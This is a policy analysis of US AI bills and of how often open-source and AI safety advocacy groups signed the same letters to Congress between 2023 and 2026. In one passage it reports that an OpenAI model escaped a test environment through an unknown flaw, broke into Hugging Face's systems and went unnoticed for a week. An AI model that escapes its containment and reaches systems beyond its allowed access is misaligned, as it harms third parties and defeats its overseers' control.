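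Most of the signatories were unions, consumer groups, children's advocates and artists' organisations. Signatories from the safety camp included the Alliance for Secure AI and Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors. The other two sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, did not sign. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different complaint from a safety group, that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

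Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI did not sign the June letter either, but their absence doesn't show whether they favour preemption. Open-source advocates would have reasons both to support and to oppose the draft. A small laboratory can't easily follow fifty sets of rules on training, and a ban on state rules would remove that burden. But many of these organisations also want the public to have some control over large AI companies, and states have made most of the AI-specific law so far. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor with a commercial stake in open models, argued in 2025 for roughly the same division as the draft, in which Congress governs how companies develop models and states police harmful uses.

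SB 53 offers a milder way to handle conflicting state and federal rules than federal preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law as an acceptable substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if the federal law is at least as strict. A company could then follow one set of rules without Congress having to override the state's. However, one of the September amendments stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

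### The FRONTIER Act and the present position

On 23 July the sponsors and four colleagues introduced the package's frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office still promises a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. Its description of the bill mentions audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, but not public compute or whistleblowers.

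The new text addresses part of the 2024 open-source letter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds for coverage at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Mozilla had wanted officials to relax the rules as models proved safe, which this would allow. Safety advocates would have reason to object, because they may want lower thresholds as training methods improve, and only Congress could lower them.

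The most demanding requirement, an assessment by a licensed outside organisation, would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. These thresholds would exclude every open-source non-profit and most companies. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation said the new version was better than the draft but still needed "critical changes".

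The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the CREATE AI Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of this session.

### One bill or several

The usual argument for combining provisions in one bill is that it attracts more votes. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 44 want public compute, 40 others want safety rules and 16 want neither. Each proposal would fail alone, but a bill containing both could get 84 votes. It would still pass if 33 of the 44 compute supporters voted against it because they disliked the safety rules.

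The shared provisions have had strong support in actual votes. SB 53 passed the California Senate unanimously when it contained only those provisions, and the House science committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0. The provisions lack money and time on the legislative calendar, and a package can help with the lack of time. CalCompute became law as part of SB 53, but only as a plan that still needs funding.

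| Bill | Shared provisions | Disputed part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | CalCompute, whistleblower protection | Duty to prevent harm from models and their derivatives | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, spring 2025 | CalCompute, whistleblower protection | None | Passed the Senate 37–0, then expanded |
| SB 53, final | CalCompute, narrower whistleblower protection | Rules for frontier developers | Signed in September 2025 |
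| Great American AI Act draft | NAIRR, whistleblower protection | Three-year ban on state laws about AI development | Sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately |
| CREATE AI Act | NAIRR | None | Approved by a House committee; no floor vote by early September |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Whistleblower protection | None | In committee more than a year after introduction |

Separate bills make it easier to judge whether a group really supports a provision. A group that endorses the CREATE AI Act has endorsed public compute, whereas a group that endorsed SB 53 may have cared only about incident reports. Separate bills also protect the shared provision from bargaining over something else. If whistleblower protections and transparency rules are in different bills, legislators cannot remove contractors from the first in exchange for smaller fines under the second.

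Separate bills for the shared provisions may have nobody to fight for them. Obernolte sponsors the House versions of both federal bills, but he also wrote the draft package and the FRONTIER Act with Trahan. A legislator can ask only so many favours of committee chairs and party leaders, and may prefer to use them on the bill that will attract the most attention. He may also want to hold back a popular provision for a package that needs more support.

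Introducing the shared provision separately and letting a package copy it is probably best. If the package fails, as SB 1047 did, the separate bill can still pass. Supporters can also compare the copy with the standalone text and spot a change like the missing danger ground before the vote. They should say in advance which changes would make them stop supporting the package. An organisation that likes one section but opposes the bill can say so, as Mozilla did, but it should expect the bill's author to quote only the praise.

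### Whether shared provisions are bait

Critics of these packages suspect that the popular provisions are there to make the unpopular ones look generous. CalCompute offers some evidence for this. On 7 August 2025, SB 53's sponsors and 31 other signatories sent the Assembly's appropriations committee a letter, published by Encode (2025), that called the cluster "groundbreaking" and said it would help universities and start-ups. They also assured the committee that the cluster would add nothing to the state's costs, because it depended on a future appropriation. A sceptic could fairly say that they were taking credit for the cluster without committing the state to fund it.

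CalCompute was in SB 1047 months before the open-source letter, so Wiener did not add it to appease the critics behind it. In SB 53, the shared provisions came first and the rules for developers were added in July. The signatories also had a coherent reason for combining the two. They wanted light duties for the few companies that can afford frontier models and more computing power for everyone who can't. The assurance about costs was accurate and relevant to an appropriations committee.

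Both accounts could be true of different people in the same coalition, but their motives would not strengthen a weak clause or make a funded computing centre less useful to the researchers who got time on it. For open-source advocates, it matters more whether a provision has funding and a start date, and whether it would survive if the disputed part failed. The sponsors now have the transparency law they wanted, and they can still answer the suspicion about CalCompute by lobbying for its appropriation.

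## Counting how often the two camps campaigned together

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised CalCompute in a 2024 letter, and SB 53's sponsors praised it in a separate letter a year later. This could be read as joint support or as coincidence. A fairer test is to collect published letters, classify the organisations that signed them, and apply the same rule to every list of signatories. Anyone can then repeat the count with different assumptions.

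### Four levels of cooperation

An organisation makes a separate statement when it supports a measure in its own name, as the AI Alliance did when it published its support for making NAIRR permanent through the CREATE AI Act. A list of endorsers, like the one in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), also counts as separate statements, because the groups on it may never have spoken to each other.

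Parallel letters are separate group letters in which the two camps ask for the same thing, each without signatures from the other camp. They count only if they appeared within six months of each other, because letters further apart were probably not coordinated.

A letter counts as shared if it has at least one signatory from each camp. Signing may have required only one email, so a shared letter shows little more than a willingness to be publicly associated with the other camp.

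A campaign counts as joint if a published source names at least one organisation from each camp as having drafted the document or gathered the signatures. Being listed first isn't proof that an organisation did either, though it is a strong hint when the list isn't alphabetical.

Shared letters and joint campaigns are joint advocacy. Separate statements and parallel letters are parallel advocacy.

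### How to class the signers

An organisation's class depends on its main work and stays the same in every letter:

- Open-source advocates include Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the Open Source Initiative, the Free Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation.
- AI safety advocates include Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, the Alliance for Secure AI, and the Center for AI Safety with its lobbying arm. Research groups such as FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also belong here.
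- Digital-rights groups include the Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.
- Companies include Meta, Anthropic and every other firm that signs, together with trade associations.
- Universities, unions, children's groups, whistleblower groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) belong to none of these classes.

The strict count requires an open-source advocate and a safety advocate on the same document. The broad count requires only one organisation from either camp, and its partner can be a digital-rights group or a company.

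A signature counts only if the person signed for an organisation. This excludes the 2024 safe-harbour letter, whose signers spoke for themselves. The count also covers only American federal policy, which excludes the letters on California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

Signatories' names need checking by eye because they aren't always written the same way. Encode has signed as Encode Justice, Encode AI and Encode. One letter has Hugging Face as a single word, and another misspells EleutherAI as "EluetherAI", which a search for the correct spelling would miss.

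### Three letters for the CREATE AI Act

In the autumn of 2024, supporters of the CREATE AI Act sent Congress three letters in eight weeks. Committees in both chambers had approved the bill and 67 House members had co-sponsored it, but only a few weeks of the session remained.

TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, led the letter of 26 September, signed by 14 trade and policy groups, including ARI and the Computing Research Association. The signers asked House leaders to pass the bill by itself or attach it to must-pass legislation, and warned about China's spending on AI. Nine of the 14 had also signed a November 2023 letter for the same bill, published by Chamber of Progress (2023). No organisation from either camp signed either letter.

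EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed the letter of 18 November, but no safety organisation did. The other signers included Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and 51 universities, campuses and university systems. The signers wanted Congress to fund NAIRR as well as authorise it, and they wrote about drug discovery, weather prediction and chip design. Many of the companies and non-profits, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, were already contributing to the NAIRR pilot, which is a simpler explanation for the list of signers than a campaign by open-source advocates.

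Eleven groups signed the letter of 21 November, including the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, but no open-source advocate did. SIIA (2024), a software trade association that also signed, published a copy. The signers listed threats, including bioweapons and misaligned autonomous agents, and then asked Congress to finish three pairs of AI bills. They described the CREATE AI Act as a way to give researchers the computing power "to analyze new AI models and understand their risks".

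The two November lists of signatories have no name in common. Both camps wanted the same bill in the same week, but each sent its own letter with its own reasons, so this case counts as parallel letters. One letter mentioned drug discovery and the other bioweapons. Both are reasonable points to raise with a legislator, but a single letter would have had to leave one out or be much blander.

If Anthropic counts as a safety organisation, the letter of 18 November would become a shared letter, with EleutherAI and Hugging Face from the open-source camp and Anthropic from the safety camp. There is some reason to count it that way. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted Anthropic's absence from the July 2026 open-weights letter, and that absence put it closer to the safety camp than to its competitors.

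It still makes more sense to class Anthropic as a company. It signed the November letter alongside many other AI firms, and the letter was about competitiveness and science. The three safety organisations lobbying for the bill that week did not sign the letter. If the two camps appear allied only when one company is reclassified, the evidence for an alliance is weak.

### The whistleblower letter of June 2025

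Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 10 June 2025. They argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", which ordinary whistleblower law does not cover.

Encode and the Secure AI Project signed for the safety camp. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge, ARI, consumer and labour groups, and several organisations that represent whistleblowers also signed. Neither Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI nor any other open-source advocate did.

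This letter is from one camp under the strict count but shared under the broad count, because digital-rights groups signed it with safety groups. A campaigner could truthfully tell Cassidy's staff that the bill had support well beyond people who worry about catastrophe, but not that the open-source camp supported it.

### Letters on NIST and the AI Safety Institute

The two camps did sign the same letters about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but has no power to regulate.

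On 23 April 2024, 88 organisations asked Senate appropriators to give NIST another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The signature list published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) includes EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the Free Software Foundation and LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation. It also includes Encode Justice, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Policy. Hugging Face and EleutherAI were apparently willing to sign alongside groups that had asked for permits or a pause because the request was so narrow.

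According to the Federation of American Scientists, five organisations led the letter: ARI, the Center for AI Safety, Public Knowledge, the software trade association BSA, and the Federation itself. The letter is a joint campaign under the broad count because the Center for AI Safety helped lead it, but a shared letter under the strict count because no open-source advocate did.

In July, 49 organisations asked Congress to permanently establish the AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST, in law. EleutherAI and the Free Software Foundation signed, as did Encode Justice, the Future of Life Institute and several other safety groups. The follow-up on 21 October, from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (2024), had 66 signatories. Hugging Face signed both, but the Future of Life Institute and the Free Software Foundation signed only the first.

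The October request was for more than money. The signers wanted an institute that would test AI systems before deployment. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta therefore supported government testing of models by a body that could not block a release. For anyone drafting a rule without licensing, this is the best evidence in the record that open-source advocates will publicly support something more demanding than disclosure.

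The organisers of these letters were proud of bringing industry and safety groups together, but nobody presented the letters as an alliance between open-source and safety advocates. ARI announced the October letter under the headline *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* described the July signers in much the same way. EleutherAI and Hugging Face were two of the 66 signers in October.

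In May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published another funding letter with 24 signers, 73% fewer than a year earlier. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI signed again, but none of the open-source advocates did. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and IBM were also missing, so the open-source advocates' absence may not reflect a quarrel with the safety groups, even though the new letter put more weight on preventing misuse.

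EleutherAI signed again in April 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter with 26 signers. FAR.AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm also signed. By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The letter is the only shared one from 2026 in the count and the shortest from any year.

The campaign achieved little that its signers could take credit for. In May 2025, signers were still asking for the same $47.7 million as in 2024. Congress gave the institute $10 million for 2024, and the April 2026 signers reported that it had again received $10 million. The institute still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act proposed one.

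### Letters against federal preemption

Mozilla and Encode signed four letters together in 2025, all against preemption. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, was behind all of them.

The first letter, on 19 May, concerned a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a House budget bill. More than 140 organisations joined it, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. On 25 June the group wrote to the Senate, where the ban's sponsors had tied it to broadband funding, which Demand Progress called "budgetary blackmail". On 23 July it wrote to President Trump about reports that his AI Action Plan would include preemption. The fourth letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), concerned the annual defence bill and was sent on 19 November. The Alliance for Secure AI signed that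 one as well.

The four letters share much of their text and most of their signers, so it is more accurate to count them as one campaign than as four separate decisions by Mozilla to work with Encode. The signers of the May and June letters acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

These lists are also long. The November one has more than 250 names, including school superintendents, musicians' unions and groups opposed to nuclear power. When an organiser invites that many groups, some from both camps will probably accept. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* named Mozilla first among the signers, ahead of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and did not mention Encode.

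Encode also ran its own campaign, leading two letters on 27 and 30 June 2025 with Common Sense Media and other children's groups. The Future of Life Institute signed the second, but no open-source advocate signed either. Both letters made the same request to the Senate as the one Mozilla and Encode had signed days earlier, so they count as parallel letters.

The opponents of preemption won twice that year. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill, and the text of the defence bill released on 7 December left preemption out. In its 2026 letter, Demand Progress credited the second victory to state legislators, attorneys general and the public. It would be hard to show that two camps among several hundred organisations decided either outcome.

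When the same organiser wrote against the Great American AI Act in June 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI was the only signatory left from either camp. Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology were also missing. The list of signatories had roughly halved, as with the NIST letters, so Mozilla's absence may be unrelated to Encode's.

In their December 2025 letter, the whistleblower groups refused to trade whistleblower protection for preemption. No organisation from either camp signed it, but seven people signed as individuals (Transparency International U.S.), including Daniel Kokotajlo and Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. Counting them as safety advocates would give the letter signers from the safety camp, but still none from the open-source camp.

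### Letters that only one camp signed

The closest thing to a joint campaign by an open-source advocate was with a digital-rights group. In March 2024, when the Commerce Department was asking for views on open models, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent it *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* confirms that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted the submission.

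The signers asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools. They opposed broad export controls on weights and wanted better measures of risk than training computation alone. They also conceded that openness sometimes makes risks worse. A moderate safety group could have accepted much of this, but none signed. A month later, EleutherAI signed the NIST letter along with nearly the whole safety camp.

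No safety organisation was among the original 25 signers of the July 2026 open-weights letter either, which is unsurprising because signing it meant taking a side in the main dispute between the camps.

A more revealing case came a week later. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice. An open-source company was the victim of the kind of accident that safety advocates warn about. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), as did Public Knowledge and ARI. Neither Hugging Face nor any other open-source advocate signed it.

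Hugging Face may have stayed off the letter for ordinary reasons, such as legal advice after the break-in or a wish to keep on good terms with OpenAI. Besides an investigation, the signers also asked Congress to consider binding safeguards for the development of frontier models, which is a larger commitment. A letter that asked only for an investigation would have been a better test of the alliance.

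The September 2026 letter about the secret White House framework, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had a similar result.

### The full list and the totals

In the table, "one camp" means that only one camp signed and the other sent no matching letter within six months. "Neither" means no organisation from either camp signed. Where no source names an organiser, the table gives the signatory placed out of alphabetical order at the top of the list.

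| Date | Request | Organiser | Open-source advocates | AI safety advocates | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | Pass the CREATE AI Act | TechNet heads the list | None | None | Neither | Neither |
| 25 Mar 2024 | Avoid broad limits on open models | Mozilla, Center for Democracy and Technology | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Open Source Initiative | None | One camp | Joint campaign |
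| 23 Apr 2024 | Fund NIST's AI work | ARI, Center for AI Safety, Public Knowledge and two others | EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Free Software Foundation, LF AI & Data | Center for AI Safety, Encode, Future of Life Institute and others | Shared letter | Joint campaign |
| 29 Jul 2024 | Make the AI Safety Institute permanent | ARI and a trade association head the list | EleutherAI, Free Software Foundation | Encode, Future of Life Institute and others | Shared letter | Shared letter |
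| 26 Sep 2024 | Pass the CREATE AI Act | TechNet | None | None | Neither | Neither |
| 21 Oct 2024 | Make the AI Safety Institute permanent | ARI and a trade association | EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Encode, Center for AI Policy and others | Shared letter | Shared letter |
| 18 Nov 2024 | Pass the CREATE AI Act | Not stated | EleutherAI, Hugging Face | None | Parallel letters | Shared letter |
| 21 Nov 2024 | Pass the CREATE AI Act and other bills | Center for AI Policy heads the list | None | Center for AI Policy, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Parallel letters | Shared letter |
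| 15 May 2025 | Fund NIST's AI work | Not stated; ARI published it | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute and others | One camp | Shared letter |
| 19 May 2025 | Reject preemption | Demand Progress | Mozilla | Encode | Shared letter | Shared letter |
| 10 Jun 2025 | Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not stated | None | Encode, Secure AI Project | One camp | Shared letter |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Reject preemption | Demand Progress | Mozilla | Encode | Shared letter | Shared letter |
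| 27 Jun 2025 | Reject preemption | Encode and children's groups head the list | None | Encode | Parallel letters | Shared letter |
| 30 Jun 2025 | Reject preemption | Common Sense Media, Encode and two others head the list | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute | Parallel letters | Shared letter |
| 23 Jul 2025 | Reject preemption | Demand Progress | Mozilla | Encode | Shared letter | Shared letter |
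| 19 Nov 2025 | Reject preemption | Demand Progress | Mozilla | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Shared letter | Shared letter |
| 2 Dec 2025 | Reject preemption, protect whistleblowers | National Whistleblower Center heads the list | None | None | Neither | Neither |
| 21 Apr 2026 | Fund NIST's AI work | ARI heads the list | EleutherAI | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, FAR.AI, Alliance for Secure AI | Shared letter | Shared letter |
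| 18 Jun 2026 | Reject the Great American AI Act | Demand Progress | None | Alliance for Secure AI | One camp | Shared letter |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Avoid restrictions on open weights | Not stated; Nvidia published it | Mozilla, Hugging Face, Linux Foundation | None | One camp | Shared letter |
| 31 Jul 2026 | Investigate the Hugging Face break-in | Public Citizen heads the list | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute, Alliance for Secure AI | One camp | Shared letter |
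| 9 Sep 2026 | Publish the White House framework | ARI, Center for Democracy and Technology | None | Alliance for Secure AI | One camp | Shared letter |

Of the 22 documents, eight are shared letters under the strict count and none is a joint campaign. Four are parallel letters, seven come from one camp, and three from neither.

By the broad count, 19 of the 22 had joint advocacy, including two with joint campaigns. Because so many qualify, the count doesn't distinguish much among them. It mainly confirms that both camps have many allies among companies and digital-rights groups.

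The eight shared letters contain only three requests: money for NIST, a statute for the AI Safety Institute, and the defeat of preemption. The letters on NIST come closest to the provisions that both camps say they support, because voluntary testing and standards are a form of oversight without licensing. None of the eight covers whistleblower protection, a safe harbour for researchers or public compute, even though the two camps' stated positions on public compute are nearly identical.

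The open-source signers also split into two groups. EleutherAI signed all four shared letters about NIST and its institute, and Hugging Face signed two of them, but neither signed a letter about preemption. Mozilla signed all four letters about preemption and none about NIST. Among the AI safety groups, Encode signed seven of the eight letters. Public Knowledge, which belongs to neither camp, is the only organisation that signed all eight.

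The strict total of eight changes if some organisations are classified differently. It rises to nine if Anthropic counts as a safety organisation. It falls to seven if EleutherAI counts as a research laboratory instead of an open-source advocate, because it was the only open-source advocate on the April 2026 letter. It falls to five if Encode is left out of both camps on the grounds that it still campaigns on many subjects besides severe harm. Counting ARI as a safety organisation adds no shared letters.

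### What the count leaves out

The strict total for joint campaigns is the least certain number here because public letters show only part of lobbying. Staff at Mozilla and Encode may have exchanged drafts, divided up congressional offices or agreed to keep quiet about a clause, none of which would appear in a public letter. Several letters also have no named organiser, so some of them could have been joint efforts.

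Some lists of signers are incomplete. On 21 May 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) announced a letter against preemption that it led with Encode and two other groups. The table omits this letter because the announcement does not name all 77 signers. For the open-weights letter, the table includes only the original 25 signers, not the 270 or more added later. If any of the later signers is a safety organisation, the letter would count as shared.

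Excluding personal signatures discards real evidence, as with Kokotajlo and Russell, but including them would require deciding which job each person was speaking for. Joelle Pineau, for example, signed the March 2024 openness letter as a professor at McGill University while she was also leading AI research at Meta.

The 22 documents are not a random sample, so the eight shared letters among them can't be used to estimate how often the camps cooperate. Organisations are more likely to publish a letter that succeeded or attracted famous names. Four of the eight also come from one organiser reusing the same text, so counting them separately overstates the cooperation.

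The totals also apply only to the United States. Two well-known documents from Europe suggest that the two camps campaigned separately there, though two are too few for a count. When Hugging Face and EleutherAI asked the European Union in July 2023 for proportionate duties under the AI Act, their partners were GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data. None of them was a safety organisation. Mozilla published its joint statement on safety and openness that autumn, on the eve of the British government's AI safety summit, but individuals rather than organisations signed it, so it would not count under the rule. A European count could start with the responses to the EU's consultations on its code of practice, checking who signed each response together.

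## Deciding whether to campaign jointly or separately

Open-source and AI safety advocates signed eight letters together between 2024 and 2026, but those letters don't show whether signing together helped, and no study appears to have tested this for AI policy. Political scientists have studied similar coalitions on other issues, and their results can help an organisation choose between a joint letter, a letter of its own and no letter at all.

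### Diverse support in Congress

Most bills die in committee. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, looked at 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 to see which ones committees took up. He counted the different industries and causes among each bill's supporters, then subtracted the number among its opponents. On this measure, three drug companies count as one interest, but a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

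Bills with much more diverse support (one standard deviation above the average instead of one below) were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get committee consideration. The same increase in the number of supporters, net of opponents, was associated with a 10.8-point decrease in that likelihood. Campaign contributions made no reliable difference. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, a summary of the journal article that followed, Lorenz adds that diversity helped more when no party controlled both chambers and the presidency, and recommends "diverse, if not necessarily strange, bedfellows".

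Those percentages describe very large differences, of about 18 interests or 43 organisations, and one more signature has a much smaller effect. If supporters already outnumber opponents, Lorenz's coefficients imply that adding a group from a new interest raises the odds of committee consideration by about 2%, while adding one from an interest already represented lowers them by about 1%. Adding a new interest would raise a bill's chance from 20% to roughly 20.3%.

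Lorenz counted the positions that groups took, whether or not they shared a letter. Mozilla and Encode would therefore add as much diversity by endorsing a bill separately as by signing the same letter. His results are a reason to seek public endorsements from both camps, but not to make them agree on a text.

The number of organisations endorsing a bill seems to matter more as the bill advances. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) used nearly 100,000 letters that members of Congress sent one another between 1999 and 2010, many of them asking for support for a bill. Early on, an endorsement from a group with many ties to other lobbying organisations attracted cosponsors. Later, bills with more endorsing organisations were more likely to pass. On this evidence, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still in committee, would gain most from a few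 well-connected supporters of different kinds, while the CREATE AI Act, which is waiting for a floor vote, needs more endorsing organisations.

### Diverse support elsewhere

Maraam Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) is closer to the case of a joint letter because it examines comments that groups signed together. The comments addressed nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find wording that the comments shared with the final rules.

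Coalitions of different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group, had more influence by this measure, but coalitions of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar suggested that mixed coalitions produce better information, and that officials with thousands of comments to read see the effort to bridge differences as a sign of credibility. She also pointed out that adding five words to a rule can change what it does. A joint comment therefore seems well suited to a narrow drafting question, such as how to define good-faith research.

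Diverse coalitions can also do worse than less diverse ones. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) followed 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that when many groups are watching, policymakers worry more about the breadth of support and coalition members have more reason to overcome their differences. When an issue attracts little lobbying, members still have to put effort into cooperating.

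The evidence is more encouraging for groups with little money. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argues that advocates for the poor made up for their lack of resources by working with diverse partners before the American welfare reform of 1996. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that support letters from smaller, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee, especially when the letters came from different kinds of organisation.

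### Studies that find no benefit

Hanegraaff and Pritoni's *United in fear* (2019) reports that most studies comparing coalitions with groups working alone find that coalitions have no effect on policy success, or a negative one. It suggests this is because weaker groups are the ones that look for partners. In its survey of about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at EU level, groups that feared for their influence or survival were more likely to form coalitions. If coalitions attract weak groups with difficult causes, a poor success rate doesn't prove that working together reduced their chances.

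Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* reached a similar conclusion about groups that lobby American agencies on behalf of disadvantaged people. Organisational diversity and money predicted these groups' influence, but working in a coalition did not by itself.

A legislator also has a theoretical reason to prefer separate letters. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models two groups that can each pay to find out whether a policy is good, and a policymaker who compares the policy with an alternative. With Dodyk's illustrative numbers, the policy has a 25% chance of being good at the start and a 60% chance after one favourable finding, which implies 87% after two. If the alternative is worth 70% on the same scale, the groups need two favourable findings to win, so they pool what they know and everyone gains.

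If a policy needs only a 50% chance of being good to match the alternative, one favourable finding is enough to persuade policymakers. Competition then pushes groups that lobby separately to reveal what they have found. A coalition can show a favourable finding and hide an unfavourable one, even though the two together would put the chance that the policy is good at only 33%.

Real letters contain less evidence than the groups in this model gather, but the concern still applies to them. The two camps sent separate letters supporting the CREATE AI Act, which at least gave Congress both sets of reasons.

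### How far the findings apply to AI policy

Mozilla and Encode hold different beliefs about AI, but both are non-profits that work on technology policy. A joint letter from them may therefore be closer to the bipartisan coalitions in Dwidar's study, which gained nothing from being bipartisan, than to a partnership between a company and a charity. Either camp would probably add more variety to its letter by recruiting a hospital association or a trade union than by recruiting the other camp.

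A bipartisan mix could still help by motivating members. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may put more work into such a coalition if they see its breadth as a sign that it will succeed.

A legislator also has to know that the two camps usually disagree for their agreement to mean much. Scott Wiener and Jay Obernolte have dealt with both camps for years, but a senator on an appropriations committee may see only two more technology groups asking for money.

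The data are also old, ending in 2014 for Lorenz and 2010 for Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues. MapLight, the non-profit that recorded the positions Lorenz used, did not choose its bills at random, and groups may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to advance. Much of American AI policy in 2026 came from executive orders and a confidential framework, with no public comment process like the one Dwidar studied. AI advocates can reasonably rely on the direction of these findings, but not on the percentages.

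### Why the camps may act separately

Nobody at Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI or Encode appears to have explained publicly why the two camps have not campaigned together. The explanations here are inferences from who signed what, with some support from research on other lobby groups.

**One side may give the provision low priority.** This explanation fits whistleblower protection best. No open-source advocate endorsed SB 53 in the spring of 2025, when it contained only shared provisions and had no registered opponents. Published policy priorities and federal lobbying reports, which list the bills that paid lobbyists worked on, would help confirm the explanation. It fits public compute less well, because EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed a letter supporting the CREATE AI Act.

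**Each side may find it easier to sign with closer allies.** Hanegraaff and Pritoni list the drawbacks of a coalition, whose members have to coordinate, compromise and share the credit. *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (Hojnacki, 1997) found that groups saw more value in alliances when they faced strong organised opposition or when an organisation they thought pivotal had already joined. That matches the AI record quite well. Mozilla and Encode signed together against preemption, which had powerful backers, while the two camps wrote separate letters supporting public compute, which hardly anyone opposed. The best evidence would be whether either camp invited the other to sign in November 2024. If neither did, we can't infer from the separate letters whether they were willing to sign together.

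Earlier fights may have left distrust, but the timing of two events counts against distrust as a general explanation for separate campaigns. EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to SB 1047 in August 2024. On 21 October, three weeks after the veto, they signed a letter supporting the AI Safety Institute alongside Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Distrust could still make people unwilling to share drafts or strategy, which requires more trust than signing the same letter. Interviewing the staff involved would be the only good test.

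**Funders or members may object to a joint campaign.** There is no public evidence of this, such as a withdrawn signature, a grant condition or a members' vote. Party politics can similarly constrain interest groups. In Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes groups under pressure to follow a party line on issues outside their expertise, which loses them the broader coalitions they need. Trade associations seem more exposed to such pressure than non-profits, since a single large member can threaten to leave.

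**Signing may lend credibility to the other side's larger programme.** An open-source group could reasonably worry that its name will be used to argue for licensing, and a safety group that its name will be used to defend unrestricted releases. Hugging Face nevertheless signed the April 2024 letter on funding for NIST with the Future of Life Institute, though that letter had many signatories and a narrow request. A letter with five signatories would be a harder test of whether groups will sign despite this worry. If a group demands a disclaimer or refuses to appear beside one named organisation, that would suggest this worry explains its reluctance.

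**Open-source advocates may have too few policy staff.** They have signed shared letters but left the organising to others. We would expect this if an organisation's only policy person had time to approve a letter but not to spend a month negotiating one. Staff lists and the time each organisation took to reply would help show whether they lack staff or interest.

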